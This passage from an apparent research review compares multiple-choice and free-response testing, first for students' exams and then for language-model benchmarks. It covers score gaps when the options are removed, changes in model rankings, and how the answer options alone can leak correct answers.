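Each student also had a total score in each format, and the two totals correlated at 0.70 and 0.83 on the two versions of the midterm and at 0.69 and 0.66 on the final. This looks like moderate agreement, but each student's two totals came from different problems, with only two per format on the midterm and three on the final.

A fairer standard is how well any two halves of the exam would agree. The six problems on the final had a reliability of 0.79, so by the Spearman–Brown formula, two halves of three problems each should correlate at about 0.79/(2 − 0.79) = 0.65. The multiple-choice and free-response halves correlated slightly more strongly than that, so splitting the exam by format produced no more disagreement than an arbitrary split would have. However, each version had fewer than 70 students, so the study could have missed a modest effect of format.

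The free-response scores were less reliable than they look. Slepkov and Shiell each graded every written answer on the midterm, and two paid senior students did the same on the final. The graders' scores correlated at between 0.79 and 0.95, which most researchers would call good. Yet on two problems in the final, one grader gave an average of 15 points more than the other, almost as much as the gap between the formats. The student graders were no more consistent on the problems that had a detailed rubric. With graders differing this much, some of the disagreement between formats must come from the grading.

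### Equal averages, different answers

Wilcox and Pollock eliminated the gap in average scores. They wanted an easier-to-grade version of a free-response electrostatics test for advanced physics students at the University of Colorado Boulder. Ordinary multiple-choice questions did not work because many students gave partly correct reasons that no single option could capture. In the new version, students choose a method for solving the problem and then tick every statement that supports their choice. They earn credit for reasons that fit the method and lose some for reasons that contradict it. Simulated students who ticked at random scored 13%.

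Wilcox and Pollock split two classes into halves with similar midterm scores. The 45 students who took the new version averaged 54.3%, and the 49 who took the free-response version averaged 54.6%. When they rescored the new version with no credit for incomplete answers, its average fell to 42.8%, about 12 points below the free-response average. They had designed the partial credit to match the free-response rubric, so the similar averages partly show that the match worked.

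Differences on individual questions also cancelled out in the averages. Three of the 16 questions were significantly easier in the new version, and several others were slightly harder. One question is about the electric field far away from a cube that is neutral overall but has positive charge in one half and negative charge in the other. More students found the right method when the options included the statement that the cube will look like a dipole, a pair of opposite charges. On another question, a tempting but wrong statement led more students to choose Gauss's law, the wrong method for that problem.

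Each version correlated at 0.79 with the students' other exams in the course. These correlations don't show that the two versions would rank students the same way, because two tests can each correlate at 0.79 with a third and at only 0.25 with each other. The correlation between the two versions is probably much higher than 0.25, since both asked the same questions, but it couldn't be measured because no student took both.

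Wilcox and Pollock also checked whether the listed statements covered what students write for themselves. Among students who gave a reason on the free-response version, an average of 74% mentioned at least one of the listed statements. The statements were based on several semesters of earlier free-response answers, which few test writers have. The free-response version was also not fully open-ended, because it began with a list of the possible methods.

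Rebello and Zollman, in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, found similarly mixed results in introductory physics. They put four questions from the Force Concept Inventory on two questionnaires, each with two questions in multiple-choice form and two in open form. Students' percentages of correct answers were close in the two formats, but many of the open answers matched none of the listed options. Rebello and Zollman then replaced the distractors that students rarely chose with common open answers. In a talk about this second phase, they reported that changing the distractors may change which ideas students bring to the problem. If so, a good distractor can cause some of the mistakes it is meant to detect.

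The agreement is weaker when the open and multiple-choice questions differ. Steinberg and Sabella (1997), in *Performance on multiple-choice diagnostics and complementary exam problems*, wrote open exam problems at the University of Maryland to match several questions from the Force Concept Inventory. Students took the inventory in the last week of the semester and the problems a week later in the final exam. Wilcox and Pollock report that the scores correlated moderately and that individual students often gave different kinds of answers to the two. The difference in format can't explain all of this, because the final exam also used other wording, counted towards the grade and came after a week of revision.

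An experiment in introductory biology at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln found a large gap between the formats, even with nearly identical questions. In one format, students judged four statements per question as true or false. In the other, they wrote an answer, which graders checked for the same four ideas. The instructors used 32 such questions over four exams with 405 students, and swapped the formats between groups. Students judged 72% of the statements correctly, but their free answers contained only 38% of the correct ideas.

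Guessing could explain nearly all of this gap, since a student who knows 38% of the statements and guesses the rest would get 69% right on average. But the free answers don't show that the students lacked the other ideas. For 55% of the ideas, the graders could not tell what the student thought, usually because the answer never mentioned the point. For example, 64% of students correctly judged a statement containing the misconception that fertilisation adds new gene variants to a population, but only 5% of free answers ruled out that misconception. A student can correctly explain how fertilisation increases diversity without mentioning it.

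Students' errors also differed between the two formats. Students misjudged 28% of the statements but wrote down the corresponding wrong idea only 7% of the time, and the statements they misjudged most often did not reliably match the errors they wrote. Weaker students wrote vaguer answers than stronger ones, but not more wrong ideas. Graders could not classify 76% of the ideas written by the bottom quarter of the class. When the free response is an explanation, an instructor may learn more about misconceptions from students' judgments of a list of statements than from what they write.

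Students seem to find it easier to choose an explanation than to write one. Liu, Lee and Linn (2011) tested school science questions whose options were explanations and found them harder than most ordinary multiple-choice questions but easier than questions that asked for a written explanation.

### Evidence from other subjects

Researchers outside physics have mostly asked whether the two formats measure the same ability. This is a question about rank agreement.

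Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, compared the two formats using 199 eighth-graders. They wrote two sets of questions on mathematical reasoning and two on verbal comprehension. They turned each set into a free-response test and two multiple-choice tests, one where students picked the right answer and one where they crossed out the options they believed to be wrong. In mathematics, all three formats measured the same ability. In verbal comprehension, the free-response format measured something different from both multiple-choice formats. The same students took all twelve tests, so the difference between mathematics and verbal comprehension can't come from comparing different groups of students.

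Short factual questions behave more like the mathematics. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* (Goecke, Staab and colleagues, 2022) tested general knowledge online with questions such as "What is the capital of Sweden?" The questions came with four options, with a hint such as the first letter of the answer, or with neither. Questions without options were clearly harder. But in a second study the three formats measured the same ability, so people who know more facts will tend to score higher in any of them.

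The formats also agreed on an exam that requires answers longer than a word or a number. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990), in *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, analysed the Advanced Placement exam in computer science, which American high-school students take after a year-long college-level course. In each of two random halves of the data, a statistical model with a single ability behind both formats fitted better than one with a separate ability for each. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of question may require overlapping skills, or that one year is too short for students to become much better at one skill than at another. If the second explanation is right, the result would apply only to beginners, because experienced programmers have had years to become good at reading code but poor at writing it, or the reverse.

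In biology, agreement between the two formats differed for men and women. *Comparative Validity of Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items on the Advanced Placement Examination* (Bridgeman, 1989) compared how well the two parts of the exam predicted first-semester biology grades for 432 students at 11 colleges. For men, multiple-choice and essay scores predicted grades about equally well, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.46, but for women the correlations were 0.49 and 0.29. A single correlation per format for all students would have hidden this difference. Noisy essay grading alone doesn't seem to explain the women's lower essay correlation, because it should have lowered the men's too.

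The largest samples come from two international tests of fourth-graders. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, used results from 119,413 children in reading and 160,922 in mathematics. In the German data, multiple-choice and free-response scores each correlated with school grades at about 0.5, and the correlations for the two formats differed by no more than 0.02. The multiple-choice questions measured average pupils more precisely, while the free-response questions were more precise for very weak and very strong pupils. However, part of the agreement between formats comes from how the tests are made. Schult and Sparfeldt note that developers of such tests often try out their questions first and drop those that don't fit a single scale. This would probably remove questions on which the two formats measured different things.

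### Shared stems

Michael Rodriguez pooled much of the earlier research in 2003 and, according to Slepkov and Shiell, found an average correlation of 0.66 between the formats across 56 comparisons. Schult and Sparfeldt cite his finding that the correlation is close to 1 when the two formats use the same question stem, as do Goecke and colleagues.

The second figure is almost certainly corrected for noise, because two real tests rarely correlate at close to 1 without correction. The average of 0.66 looks uncorrected. If the tests behind it had typical reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a correlation of 0.66 would imply a true correlation of 0.66/√0.56 = 0.88. On that assumption, noise accounts for most of the gap between 0.66 and 1, and the choice of stems accounts for much of the rest.

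The contrast doesn't prove that sharing a stem causes the agreement, because the studies Rodriguez compared also differed in other ways. A question whose stem works equally well with and without options usually has a short answer, whereas researchers who compare multiple-choice questions with essays can rarely use the same stem for both. Some of the apparent benefit of shared stems may therefore come from shorter answers. Shared stems can also inflate the corrected figure, because the errors in the two formats are then not independent.

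### Conditions for agreement

Wilcox and Pollock conclude from the physics research that the two formats agree better when distractors reflect known difficulties, wrong options earn different amounts of credit, the design reduces guessing, and the test has many questions. Research in other subjects adds two conditions, that the two formats share question stems and that the test covers a narrow range of skills. Some of these conditions have much better support than others.

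| Condition | Main evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats use the same stem | Rodriguez's contrast between studies | Partly tested, since the studies also differed in other ways |
| Distractors come from real errors | Most physics studies that found agreement used such distractors | Inferred |
| The scores cover many questions | Hudson and Hudson's semester totals, and the Spearman–Brown formula | Tested |
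| Wrong options earn partial credit | Wilcox and Pollock scored the same answers in two ways | Tested for average scores only |
| Graders use a careful rubric | Slepkov and Shiell gave graders a rubric for some problems | Tested on a small scale, with no benefit |
| The test covers a narrow skill | Bennett and colleagues' explanation of their result | Inferred |

Good distractors plausibly help multiple-choice scores track free-response performance, because they reduce lucky guesses, but the evidence for this is weaker than their reputation suggests. A direct test would give students the same question stems with either research-based or carelessly written distractors, and compare both versions with free responses. Rebello and Zollman came closest, but they replaced only the distractors that few students had chosen.

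Random differences between graders must weaken a free-response test's correlation with any other test, so a careful rubric that reduced them would improve agreement between the two formats. This argument rests mostly on common sense. Slepkov and Shiell's rubric did not reduce these differences, and they describe their grading as realistic rather than ideal. High-stakes exams spend far more on training graders, and the coders of the international reading test agreed on 93% of answers on average.

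The claim that the formats agree only on tests of a narrow skill is the least certain. Traub and Fisher found that agreement depends on the subject, but verbal comprehension is not obviously a broader skill than mathematical reasoning. Goecke and colleagues' questions ranged from physics to art and law, and the formats still measured the same ability. The length and openness of the answer may matter more than the breadth of the test, since the formats agreed most closely when the answers were numbers, names or short solutions, and least closely when they were written explanations.

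Most of these conditions help the two formats rank test takers similarly but do little to make their scores equal. The Trent exams had closely matched problems, carefully written distractors and partial credit, yet students still scored 17 points higher when they were given answer options. The gap disappeared only on the two problems students had already seen.

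## How model scores and rankings change when the options are removed

When the answer options were removed, language models' average scores fell by 15 to 17 points in two comparisons from 2026, about as much as the 17-point drop among the Trent students. These drops are not closely comparable, because the Trent exams gave partial credit for second attempts and the models answered quite different questions. It is less clear whether the models' rankings also stay the same. One study found identical rankings in both formats, while others found that rankings changed.

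### The same questions with and without options

GPQA-Diamond is a subset of 198 GPQA science questions, chosen for the quality of their answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the options from these questions and gave them to 18 leading models, 11 of which had also been tested on the multiple-choice version. A panel of five language models graded the free responses by majority vote, and no model graded its own answers. On the 79 questions with a complete set of graded answers, the 11 models' mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's from 91% to 77%.

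Chen drew the 11 models from a pool of 67 that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newest reasoning models had not finished the multiple-choice run when the budget ran out, so the 11 probably lean towards slightly older systems. Models released since the June 2026 study may well show a smaller gap, because a model that scores 91% with options and 77% without them can gain at most 9 points with options but up to 23 without.

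Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, made a similar comparison with six chatbots that could search the web. Their questions, written in six languages, ask for details such as a date, a place or a number from BBC stories published the same day. On the questions for 6 April 2026, the chatbots scored 86.9% with five options. Without options, they scored between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three language models graded the answers, so their error rate more than doubled.

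The gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores was 22 points for GPT-4o mini (the weakest of the six models), 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash fell in between. The 850 pairs of answers cover only 150 different questions. Five models answered all 150, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 100, in four of the six languages, so its small gap may partly reflect the two missing languages.

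The guessing formula, p + (1 − p)/k, gives a baseline for these results:

| | Without options | Expected with options from blind guessing | Actual with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, mean of 11 models | 51% | 63% | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond, best model | 77% | 83% | 91% |
| News questions, all six chatbots | 70–71% | 76–77% | 87% |

Blind guessing could account for 12 of the 15 points that the average model lost on GPQA-Diamond when the options were removed, but for only 6 of the best model's 14 and about 6 of the news chatbots' 16. The options must have helped the best GPQA model and the news chatbots in some way beyond lucky guesses. They may have helped the weaker GPQA models in the same way, with the gain offset by distractors that misled them.

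Some of the GPQA gap may come from incomplete questions rather than the models' ability. Many multiple-choice questions are fully specified only when the options are shown, and Chandak and colleagues judged just 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions fit to ask without them. If Chen's 79 questions had the same mix, about 29 of them would be unfair as free-response questions. But even on their 126 questions, Chandak and colleagues found a drop of over 20% across 17 models, and the best model reached only 60%.

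Chen's 18 models also all failed the same 10 of the 79 free-response questions, while each of the 130 multiple-choice questions was answered correctly by at least one model. The number of free-response questions that every model failed rises to 19 if all the judges must agree that an answer is correct, and falls to 3 if one judge is enough.

Guessing could account for most of this contrast. Chen mentions guessing but still takes the contrast as strong evidence that open-ended questions make models fail together. If 18 models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that they all get it wrong is 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%. A question that none of the models can answer will therefore hardly ever show up as one that they all got wrong on a multiple-choice test.

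### Gains on particular questions

The averages do not show which questions the models get right only when they are given options. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They compared which problems it got right in multiple-choice and free-response form, and found low agreement between the two (Scott's pi of 0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer in free response.

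They also tried a harder multiple-choice test, which showed the model one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. The model earned credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% it scored in free response, but it didn't always get the same problems right, and pi rose only to 0.43. At those scores, a pi of 0.43 means that the results of the two tests matched on just over 70% of the problems, compared with the 50% expected if the results were unrelated.

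Chandak and colleagues tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models on the mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. With options, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed close to the ceiling. Without options, even the 32-billion-parameter models scored only around 60%. Someone choosing a Qwen model by its multiple-choice scores might have concluded that a larger one would be little better.

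### Why some rankings hold and others change

All three graders ranked the six news chatbots in the same order as their multiple-choice scores. This is good evidence of rank agreement, but the chatbots were easy to rank. Over the main study's two weeks, GPT-4o mini scored 69.0% with options, GPT-5 85.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 95.6%. Almost any sensible test would separate the three lowest scorers from one another and from the rest.

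A score of 95% on 150 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, about as large as the gap between the first and third chatbots in the main study. If the top three scored as close together on 6 April, their identical order in both formats was partly luck. The weakest chatbot lost the most points when the options were removed, which widened the gap between the top and bottom of the table and helped preserve the ranking.

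Chandak and colleagues found much larger changes in ranking among their 17 models when the options were removed. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped sharply on GPQA-Diamond, and R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among the models that rose.

Some movement was inevitable with so few questions. A score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of

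√(0.6 × 0.4 / 126) = 0.044

or 4.4 points. The difference between two such scores is less certain than either score alone, although it helps that both models answer the same questions, since some questions are easy or hard for everyone. If r is the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 × √(2(1 − r)). Chen measured an average r of 0.25 on multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, which gives 5.3 points. Two models would then have to be more than 10 points apart before the test could separate them with 95% confidence. Models closer than that will often swap places even if the two formats measure exactly the same ability.

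The MMLU-Pro results are more reliable. Chandak and colleagues used 493 of its questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Models' answers also correlated more strongly on MMLU-Pro in Chen's data, at 0.38, so a difference of about 5 points is enough to separate two models. Some of the changes that Chandak and colleagues report were statistically significant, so noise can't explain all of them. The choice of grader doesn't seem to explain them either, because swapping one grading model for another caused no significant changes in ranking.

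The choice of questions matters. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably on the full, unfiltered MMLU-Pro, but not on the filtered questions. Chandak and colleagues argue that questions unfit for free response merely add noise to a ranking. If so, it is odd that the full set produced more significant changes than the filtered one. One possible reason is that the full set has far more questions, about 12,000, so smaller differences can reach significance.

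That leaves training as a likely cause. The models that climbed are commercial ones tuned for conversation, where users want written answers. Several that fell are open-weight models, which anyone can download and which people often judge by their multiple-choice scores. Chandak and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation, and it fits the pattern, but there are too few models to establish it.

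Rank agreement was weakest on questions about pictures. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared both formats of visual question answering (VQA) on seven open models: Gemma 3, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Phi-3.5, Phi-4, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. It measured rank agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both formats put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

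Tau was 0.67 on V\*Bench and 0.52 on HRBench-4K, which both use high-resolution images, but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge about everyday pictures. Seven models make 21 pairs, so a tau of 0.52 means that about 16 pairs kept their order and 5 reversed it. A tau of 0.09 means a split of roughly 11 to 10, which is close to what random ordering would produce. These figures are rough because random orderings of seven models produce taus with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Only the V\*Bench value is more than two standard deviations above zero.

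The multiple-choice scores in this study also varied with the formatting of the options. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote the options in 48 ways, changing only the labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation next to them and the marks between options. On A-OKVQA, these changes alone moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-last place to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points.

One cause is the way language models split text into chunks called tokens. Some models join an opening bracket and the letter A into a single token, so the plain letter they are supposed to answer with never appears as its own token in the question. When this happened, accuracy fell by an average of 43 points for LLaVA-1.5, 31 for LLaVA-OneVision and 18 for Qwen2-VL, but it did not fall for Phi-4 or Qwen2.5-VL.

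If a test's ranking of models changes with the punctuation around its option labels, it cannot agree well with the ranking from any other test. For the visual models, changes in punctuation could shift scores by more than the differences between models, whereas the news chatbots were up to 27 points apart. Unstable labels don't fully explain the disagreement, because HRBench-4K ranked the models most consistently across the 48 versions and still reached a tau of only 0.52. Grading may also have added noise to the free-response scores, because Rosenthal and colleagues did not systematically check the language model that graded the answers.

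The seven models are also small and fairly old. In a smaller test on V\*Bench, the more recent GPT-5.2 mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% depending on how the options were written. This 4.2-point range is far smaller than a 50-point swing, but still enough to reorder models whose scores are close.

### Training on more than one format

If training explains part of the reshuffling, different training should change how well a model's success carries over from one format to another. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote each of 11,842 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open form. Each question had three wordings in every format, and a model had to answer at least two of them correctly to count as having solved the question in that format.

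Before any extra training, GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, solved 12.1% of the questions in all four formats. After training on all four formats, it solved 19.6%, on test questions it had not seen. A comparable amount of training on multiple-choice questions alone mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and left the share solved in all four formats roughly unchanged. Such training could raise a model's rank on a multiple-choice leaderboard without making it much better at writing answers.

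Liu and colleagues often recovered most of the improvement by converting only about 30% of the training questions into all four formats and leaving the rest as multiple choice. They found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 models.

GLM4-9B became more consistent across formats, but part of the improvement is a general gain in accuracy. The share of questions it solved in all four formats grew by a factor of 1.62. As a proportion of the questions solved in at least one format, it grew by a factor of only 1.35. The share solved in at least one format must therefore have grown by a factor of about 1.62/1.35 = 1.20.

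Success in all four formats is a strict measure and differs from the format gap. A model that fails only the fill-in-the-blank version of a question gets no credit for that question. Faulty rewrites also count against the model, and human checkers found that about 8% of the rewrites they examined did not preserve the answer. The result makes it likely that training on several formats narrows the gap between multiple choice and free response, but GLM4-9B still fails about four in five questions in at least one format.

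### Physics benchmarks in both formats

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PhysUniBench*, collected 3,304 undergraduate physics problems with diagrams, 1,247 of them multiple choice and 2,057 open-ended. They report scores for ten models in each format:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.6% | 51.6% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 59.7% | −4.2 |
| o3 | 43.5% | 38.4% | 5.1 |
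| o4-mini | 42.4% | 39.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 31.2% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.1% | 16.9% | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.9% | 32.8% | 0.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3% | 20.7% | 11.6 |
| Grok 3 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.9% | 42.7% | −15.8 |

The two sets contain different questions, so the last column does not isolate the effect of format. Wang and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-VL-72B attempt every problem 16 times and discarded those it reliably solved. The problems it solved some of the time became the open-ended set. Those it never solved became the multiple-choice set, with the model's wrong answers as distractors. The multiple-choice questions are therefore harder, at least for that model, and the table probably understates how much the options raise scores.

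Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored almost the same in both formats, but the multiple-choice questions were ones it had failed in all 16 attempts without options. With options, it got about a third of them right. Much of that could be guessing, since random guessing among four options would give 25%.

The ranking also changes, mostly because of one model. Kendall's tau between the two columns is 0.42 for all ten models and 0.67 without Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes last in multiple choice and third in open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty. Gemini's multiple-choice accuracy stayed between 24% and 30% at every level, while its open-ended accuracy fell steadily from 51% to 33%. A flat score near 25% looks more like a fault in how the model gave its answers, or in how a program read them, than a result of poor physics ability.

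GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 also swap places, with GPT-5 ahead by 8 points on multiple-choice questions and behind by 8 on open-ended ones. The question sets are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. But the two sets differ in their questions as well as their format, and the open-ended scores depend on the grader. GPT-5.2's score rose from 58.0% to 65.5% when Wang and colleagues regraded its answers with a different language model.

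*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) reports an even larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.7% on PhyX, a multiple-choice physics benchmark, 50.4% on the open-ended physics problems in OlympiadBench, and 33.4% on PhysOlym-A, a new set of 500 open-ended olympiad problems. Yang presents the 46-point gap between PhyX and PhysOlym-A as evidence that multiple-choice formats overstate ability, but attributes it to format, problem type and novelty together.

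The change of format can explain only part of those 46 points, and how large a part is unknown. OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A are both open-ended, so format doesn't explain the 17 points between them. Yang attributes that gap mainly to novelty, because PhysOlym-A draws on sources that are less likely to be in models' training data. The other 29 points come from a comparison in which both difficulty and format change, from multiple-choice problems at school and early undergraduate level to free-response competition problems. Difficulty alone can easily produce a gap of about that size. On the four open-ended physics benchmarks that Yang used, the same model's scores ranged from 25.4% to 50.4%.

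The language of a problem can affect a model's score as much as the options do. Yang gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 59 olympiad problems in the original Estonian and in the organisers' English translation, with no options in either version. It solved 30.5% in Estonian and 13.6% in English, a difference of 17 points.

Yang also argues that multiple-choice physics tests no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. On a sample of 1,000 PhyX questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.7% and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 73.8%. On OlympiadBench, the larger model led by almost 15 points. But it also led by 10 points on a set of 3,000 PhyX questions, which are multiple choice too. The tie therefore reflects the 1,000 questions in the sample more than the format. To measure the effect of the options, someone would have to give the models the PhyX questions without options, or write options for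 the OlympiadBench problems.

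## What the options reveal without the question

Seeing the options sometimes raises a model's score by more than blind guessing can explain, possibly because the options alone give away the answer. Researchers test for this by showing a model only the options and comparing its score, called choices-only accuracy, with chance.

Even a carefully written question can leak its answer in this way. Someone who saw only the options of Lin and Singh's friction question might notice that two of them, 14,496 and 16,308, are 0.8 and 0.9 times a third, 18,120. The remaining option, 8,460, is the correct answer.

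Chance, which is one divided by the number of options, isn't always a strict enough baseline. If C is correct slightly more often than the other letters, a model can beat chance by always choosing C. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) therefore includes a baseline that ignores the question and always picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. This baseline scored 28%, so a model's score of 28% on those questions without the stems would not be evidence that it had used the content of the options.

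### Prompting a model and training a classifier

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, prompted four open models with only the options from MMLU, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a short text). Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without stems. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a rule that always picks the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

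A model could also do this by remembering the test from its training data. To check, the same study showed the models each question with its four options left blank, so that only a memorised answer key could help. The models almost never beat the simple rule. The check was needed because a score alone doesn't identify its cause. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) makes the same point about models that answer questions on videos they haven't seen. Such a model may be relying on general knowledge, flaws in the questions or having trained on the test.

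A prompted model can easily overlook a cue, so Chandak and colleagues searched more thoroughly by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a classifier. They trained it on the options and correct answers from one set of questions, then tested it on the options from another set. Training let the model learn what correct answers in each benchmark tend to look like. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training. The trained score describes the benchmark rather than the model's unaided use of the options, because it shows how well anyone could separate right options from wrong ones without reading the question.

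| Benchmark | Chance | Trained classifier | Solved beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

SuperGPQA is a larger set of graduate-level questions modelled on GPQA, and MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, which the classifier didn't see either. The last column corrects for lucky guesses by inverting the guessing formula. For MMLU-Pro, this gives (0.41 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.34. The correction assumes the classifier either found a decisive cue or guessed blindly, which is crude, but it puts benchmarks with different numbers of options on one scale. Chandak and colleagues treat the raw accuracy as a minimum for the share of questions that can be solved without the stem. That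 overstates the share, because some of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

A low choices-only score is poor evidence that a benchmark's options contain no cues to the answer, because a weak classifier can miss them entirely. When Chandak and colleagues trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, it did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2 but learned nothing from the ten-option benchmarks. A better classifier than Qwen3-4B might find still more cues.

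### Cues in the wording

Some of the cues are easy to see once pointed out. In an MMLU-Pro question about which cell components bacteria lack, the correct option lists six components, while each of the nine distractors lists three. In the question about the entropy of expanding nitrogen, the correct answer is "0" and every distractor is a number followed by J/K.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, had a more systematic problem. Its creators meant it for free responses and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another, to catch different wordings. They also made a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that other people began showing models all the options at once. A model could then pick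 the odd one out, since several wrong options might be versions of the same claim. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% with the question hidden.

The creators responded with a version that has one right and one wrong option, so the right answer can't be found by looking for the odd one out. The classifier scored 83% on this version, so some cues must lie in the wording of individual answers. According to *Judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA, true answers are slightly longer and more hedged, and 25% of them open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

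If the openings of the two answers are independent, using the negation cue alone would raise a test taker's expected score nearly 10 points above chance. Suppose the test taker picks the answer that opens with a negation when only one of the two does, and otherwise guesses at random. Only the true answer opens with a negation in 0.25 × 0.94 = 23.5% of pairs, and only the false answer does in 0.06 × 0.75 = 4.5%. The test taker guesses on the other 72% and can expect to get half of those right, so the expected score is 23.5 + 36 = 59.5%.

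### Distractors written by models

When people write the correct answers and a model writes the distractors, a classifier can find the correct answer by telling the two kinds of writing apart, without any information about the subject. HellaSwag is built this way. Its correct endings come from video captions and how-to articles, and its distractors come from the original GPT model, which wrote far worse than current models.

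In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. They found utterly implausible wording among the distractors of 85.1% of questions, such as advice to choose seats of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Language errors appeared in 24.1% of correct endings and in at least one distractor for 68.6% of questions. Much of this gap arises because each question has three distractors. If each had an error 24.1% of the time, independently, 1 − 0.759³ = 56% of questions would have at least one. Absurd content is probably a stronger cue than bad grammar.

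Chizhov and colleagues also made GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag with the worst questions removed. Models prompted with only the options score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so by that test the filtering worked. But the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag, at 93% compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

There are two likely reasons. First, the filter removed questions without rewriting the rest, so the remaining distractors still come from the same old model and a classifier can still learn its style. Second, the filter removed questions with more than one acceptable ending. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, estimate that their share fell from 18% to 4%. The official answer stands out least in such questions, so removing them makes it stand out more on average.

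MMLU-Pro's developers tried to make MMLU harder by having GPT-4 Turbo write extra distractors. This raised the number of options from four to ten, which should have made correct guesses much less likely. Yet the classifier scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than the 39% it scored on MMLU. If it could recognise every machine-written distractor, it would be left with about four options per question, as in MMLU, and would score about 39%. The benchmarks don't contain exactly the same questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the added distractors doing little to stop a trained classifier.

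The other comparisons show the same pattern. Chandak and colleagues found much more leakage, relative to chance, in SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from language models, than in GPQA, whose developers took explicit measures against choices-only shortcuts. The classifier reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool that uses a model to write the questions and all the options. Since the model writes the correct answers too, a difference between human and machine style can't be the whole explanation. A model may also word an answer differently when asked for a correct one than when asked for a wrong one.

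### Guessing the hidden question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that answering correctly from the choices alone is not always a flaw. They gave 12 models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question stems. Without the stems, all the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations without the stems and in 25 with them.

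They then read 180 reasoning traces, the steps that models write out before answering, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model working on ARC without stems. They found five strategies:

- recalling a fact that makes an option true whatever the question is
- ruling out options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which rabbits eat mice
- noticing what some of the options have in common
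- guessing the hidden question and then answering it
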